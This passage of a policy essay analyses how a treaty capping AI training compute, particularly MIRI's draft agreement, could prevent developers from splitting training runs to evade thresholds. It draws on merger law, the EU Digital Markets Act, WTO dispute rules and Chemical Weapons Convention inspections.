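Choi's remedy might be more useful to treaty drafters. He would treat an anti-abuse doctrine as a presumption that a taxpayer can overcome by showing that the statute's text or purpose allows the arrangement. Under MIRI's draft, a developer accused of splitting a run could point to the paragraph that allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. That would be a good argument, and the drafters could remove it by rewriting the paragraph.

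### A sum, a link, an effect or a purpose

Different anti-circumvention clauses require different findings before they apply. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP. Laboratory A trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and passes the weights to Laboratory B, which continues training with another 6 × 10^23.

| What the clause depends on | What the decider has to find | Where the parties will probably disagree |
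|---|---|---|
| A sum | The two runs put 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP into one model | Whether the records are complete |
| A link | The same people control A and B | Informal control, 49% holdings |
| An effect | The model is as capable as one trained past the cap | Which tests to use, and which model to compare it with |
| A purpose | A stopped at 6 × 10^23 because of the cap | Every other reason A might have had |

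Two inspectors from hostile governments who have the same complete chip records should calculate roughly the same total compute. They could still argue about what to count, but they can settle most of that in advance. Establishing a link takes more investigation, though a treaty can list the evidence that would suffice. Finding an effect doesn't require judging anyone's state of mind, but it brings back the arguments about testing that made drafters prefer compute.

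Purpose is the hardest thing to establish because the evidence lies in the accused laboratory's emails and plans and with its staff. Prosecutors and tax authorities can often demand such evidence at home, but a rival government can't. Article XII of SALT II didn't specify whether purpose mattered, which left more room for argument.

American merger law combines a rule for adding purchases together with a test of purpose. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the government before large acquisitions and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. The basic threshold was $126.4 million in 2025. If a company buys assets from the same seller twice within 180 days, it generally has to add the purchases together. A company that pays $80 million in January and another $80 million in April therefore has to report a $160 million deal.

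If the buyer moves the second lot to September, the sum no longer applies. The government then has to rely on 16 CFR 801.90, which covers transactions or devices that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify. Officials disregard the device and apply the ordinary rules to the substance of the deal. Here they would treat the January and September purchases as one and require a notification.

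Someone still has to find that the purpose was avoidance, but the regulation limits the consequences of that finding. Regulators disregard the device and use the usual calculation to decide whether the companies had to notify. The merger does not become unlawful, though the companies may owe penalties if they closed the deal without notifying. A compute treaty could likewise require inspectors to ignore the break and add the runs together if a developer paused or changed hands to avoid the cap. An ancestry total would add them without any finding of purpose, so such a clause would mainly be useful for arrangements that the total missed, such as distillation.

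### Splitting an online service

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms, deals directly with splitting. The Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", and it presumes that a company is one if it passes a size test and a user test. The size test is EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion a year or a market value of at least €75 billion. The user test is running a service, such as a marketplace or a browser, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running.

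Under Article 13, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to circumvent these thresholds. If it does, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand any information it needs as soon as it suspects a split.

Suppose a large company has a marketplace with 60 million monthly users in the EU. It replaces the marketplace with two apps, one for clothes and one for everything else, and each has 30 million different users. The Commission could respond in several ways:

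1. It could count the apps as a single service with 60 million users, if people use both for the same purpose.
2. It could find that the company split the marketplace in order to avoid the threshold, and designate it anyway.
3. It could investigate the market and designate the company below the threshold, on the ground that its apps are important gateways between businesses and customers.

Only the second approach requires the Commission to prove a motive. The first needs a judgment about how people use the apps, and the third a much larger judgment about the market.

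In practice, how the Commission counts services has mattered more than a company's motive. Apple argued in 2023 that Safari was three browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. The Commission decided that Safari was one service because people used all the versions for the same purpose, and it didn't have to show why Apple had made three.

The Commission then used its power to designate services below the threshold on the iPad's operating system, without having to accuse Apple of evasion. The iPad had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few ordinary users. The Commission opened its investigation in September 2023 and designated the system in April 2024, almost eight months later.

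The ban on splitting is therefore a backup, and the Act would work reasonably well without it. But that depends on the Commission, which can act without the company's consent and answers to a court that both the Commission and the company must obey. Treaty drafters can copy the wording of Article 13, but they cannot create an equivalent of the Commission. They could more easily copy the smaller power to demand records on suspicion. A government would find it easier to hand over records than to admit a motive.

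### Who can act on the draft agreement

Article I of MIRI's draft comes closest to a general clause against circumvention. It forbids parties to carry out or allow anything that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence "as described in this Agreement". If "as described in this Agreement" limits the ban to activities that other articles restrict, a chain of a thousand training runs, each below 10^22 FLOP, is lawful because Article IV permits each run.

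If the ban stands alone, it could cover the whole chain. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say they included the ban because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, which supports this reading. An accuser would then have to show that the chain brought superintelligence materially closer, but would not have to show a motive. The accused government would reply that the specific permission in Article IV outweighs a general phrase in Article I, and no court would have the job of choosing between them.

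Article II of the draft also removes the need for one finding of purpose by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If a laboratory is approved for a run of 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and a software fault takes it to 1.01 × 10^24, the run is 1% over the ban, and the text provides no way for the laboratory to rebut the presumption.

The presumption matters because Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes, if it has credible evidence of activities "aimed at" superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The presumption establishes that aim. The party must still judge that its action is necessary and proportionate and, outside emergencies, must first try measures such as sanctions. So the drafters have removed the need to judge a laboratory's motives, but a government must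 make a far more serious judgment on its own before it attacks.

The table shows who decides at each step and whether the United States or China could block that step when its own conduct was in question.

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | Can the accused government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a run above 10^22 FLOP | The planned compute, then a review of the code | American and Chinese inspectors | No, either side's refusal is enough |
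| Halting a run found above the limits | The compute used | Nobody, the host government must do it | Only by breaking the treaty |
| Pausing an approved run | "Worrisome" abilities or behaviour | The technical body | Yes, by veto |
| Changing a threshold for 30 days | A security risk | The head of the technical body | Unclear |
| Keeping the change after 30 days | A vote | The Executive Council | Yes |
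| Inspecting a suspected site | Credible information | The Executive Council | Yes |
| Finding a violation | A complaint | The Executive Council | Yes |
| Protective action | Credible evidence | Any one party | No, the Council reviews it afterwards |

The steps that depend on compute could work almost automatically, and a run halted for exceeding the limits can't resume until the technical body agrees. But most of the steps needed to act against a split run depend on judgment, and the accused government can block nearly all of them, because the Executive Council acts by consensus and would at first have only two members.

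Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty for every member by consensus, so if the two governments agreed that an arrangement was evasion, they could close the gap without a vague clause. They would need the clause when they disagreed, but then the Council couldn't apply it. Its main use would be to justify one government's unilateral actions, such as sanctions.

The 30-day power is the main exception. If the Director-General, who heads the technical body, learned that a developer was chaining runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, he or she could lower the reporting threshold to 10^21 the same day. But another paragraph lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions, and the commentary stresses that this includes quick decisions. One government could therefore claim the right to cancel the change on the first day. The other would answer that a 30-day period makes no sense if one member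 can end it at once. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General can make the same change again on day 31.

Delay is a problem too. Under Article XI, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but the Council has no deadline for deciding what to do next. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could perform more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP in those five days, four times the ban's threshold.

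*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, removes the veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote about its own laboratories. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six votes could keep a 30-day threshold change in force after it would have expired.

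That is a better way to judge a dispute, but Scher and colleagues gave the two governments a veto because they think no agreement would be viable without both, and either might refuse to join a body that could outvote it. A majority could also be biased, since the other members would include allies and rivals of the accused.

### Presumptions and deadlocks

Drafters can keep some judgment but limit what it decides, for instance by using a presumption that the accused can rebut. A treaty could treat all training on the same weights as one run unless the developer showed that the pieces were separate projects. It makes sense to put this burden on the developer, who has the evidence.

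Such rebuttals have succeeded under the Digital Markets Act. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways, although all three had enough users to meet the thresholds.

The strongest objection is that somebody must judge the rebuttal, and in a two-member council the accused government can refuse to agree that its own rebuttal failed. The treaty must therefore specify what happens in a deadlock. Drafters could let the presumption stand unless both governments agree to lift it, so that the accused can't win by withholding agreement.

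World trade law made a similar change in 1995. Before then, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling's adoption. Since then, a panel's ruling has stood unless every member of the World Trade Organization agrees to reject it or a party appeals. But the United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and from December 2019 the appeals body had too few members to hear cases. Governments could then stall a ruling by appealing it. Under MIRI's draft, the two governments appoint the Director-General by consensus, so either could leave that post empty in the same way.

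A presumption could also be unfair to an innocent government. If the government could prove that two runs were separate only by revealing details of a military project, it might prefer to lose the case.

### Safe harbours and advance rulings

A safe harbour is a range of conduct that officials promise not to question. Levmore points out that American tax law has many. For instance, when a company buys back some of a shareholder's stock, the payment is certain to be taxed as a sale if the shareholder's voting share falls by more than 20% and ends up below half. Other shareholders may get the same treatment but have to argue for it.

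Safe harbours reduce the excessive caution that a vague clause can cause. Levmore gives the example of a driver who faces a huge fine for going 56 miles per hour in a 55 zone and who, unsure of the speedometer, may drive at 45. Similarly, a university unsure whether officials would call its experiments a split run might stop far short of anything the treaty was meant to prevent.

One objection to a safe harbour is that it creates another threshold to stay just below. Suppose officials promise not to ask whether a company's run of less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP is connected with anyone else's. Three companies could each add 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model and reach 1.47 × 10^24, well above the banned level.

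This objection depends on what the safe harbour counts. If it covers models whose total compute, including that of all their ancestors, is below 5 × 10^23, then a developer who stops at 4.9 × 10^23 has a model with about half the banned compute, and staying just under the line does no harm. A safe harbour is dangerous only when developers can split the quantity it measures, and the same is true of the original threshold.

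Advance rulings give certainty about a particular plan. Companies unsure whether they must report a merger can ask staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which publishes many of the answers without the companies' names. Similarly, MIRI's draft already requires written approval from inspectors for each run above 10^22 FLOP.

The value of a ruling depends on how fully the developer describes its plans. A developer planning six stages could ask about only the first, and officials could correctly approve it. Officials could make the ruling void if the developer had left out later stages it was already planning, but they would then have to prove that it was planning them. Rivals would also be reluctant to describe their next projects to each other's officials. And if the technical body published its rulings, as fairness would require, developers could use them to learn which splits it allowed.

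### Panels and automatic inspections

Drafters could also give the factual questions to a panel of engineers. The panel might have ten days to report whether one set of model weights was derived from another and how much compute went into each. It would not consider motive. MIRI's draft lets the Council ask the technical body to hold closed sessions and recommend a solution, but it sets no deadline.

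A deadline can help the accused government, which controls access to the records and the chips and can stall until the panel has to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. To prevent this, the treaty would need to count missing records against whoever withheld them. The draft does this in one place, where the technical body can refuse a training run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. But engineers can answer only the question they are given, and if the treaty's rule depends on purpose, governments will have to decide.

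Drafters could also make the inspection automatic and leave only the penalty to judgment. Inspecting an innocent laboratory does much less harm than imposing sanctions on an innocent country, so they can accept a cruder trigger for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of another member, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the convention but reversed this default, so that an inspection goes ahead only if the Council approves.

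The inspections are still fast. The inspected government must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and until then officials from another party can watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the inspected government and the one that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, so the inspected government could cause delay at that step too, unless the technical body already had an agreed list.

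Even automatic inspections may go unused. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although governments accused each other of violations during that time. The more serious objection is that inspections may not deter anyone if the accused government can block the penalty, because its laboratory would lose some secrecy but keep the model.

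A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the laboratory to stop training on the suspect weights as soon as the inspection began, and to resume only when both governments agreed. The draft already treats runs found above the limits roughly this way. A deadlock would then leave the chips idle, giving the accused government a reason to cooperate.

It would also give every government a way to stop a competitor's lawful work. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each one froze a project for 30 days, a rival could cause 600 days of delay a year, enough to keep at least one project frozen at all times. Drafters could add fines for baseless requests, but somebody would have to decide which requests were baseless. A limit of two or three freezes a year would not require that judgment, and governments would probably save their freezes for the cases they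 took most seriously.
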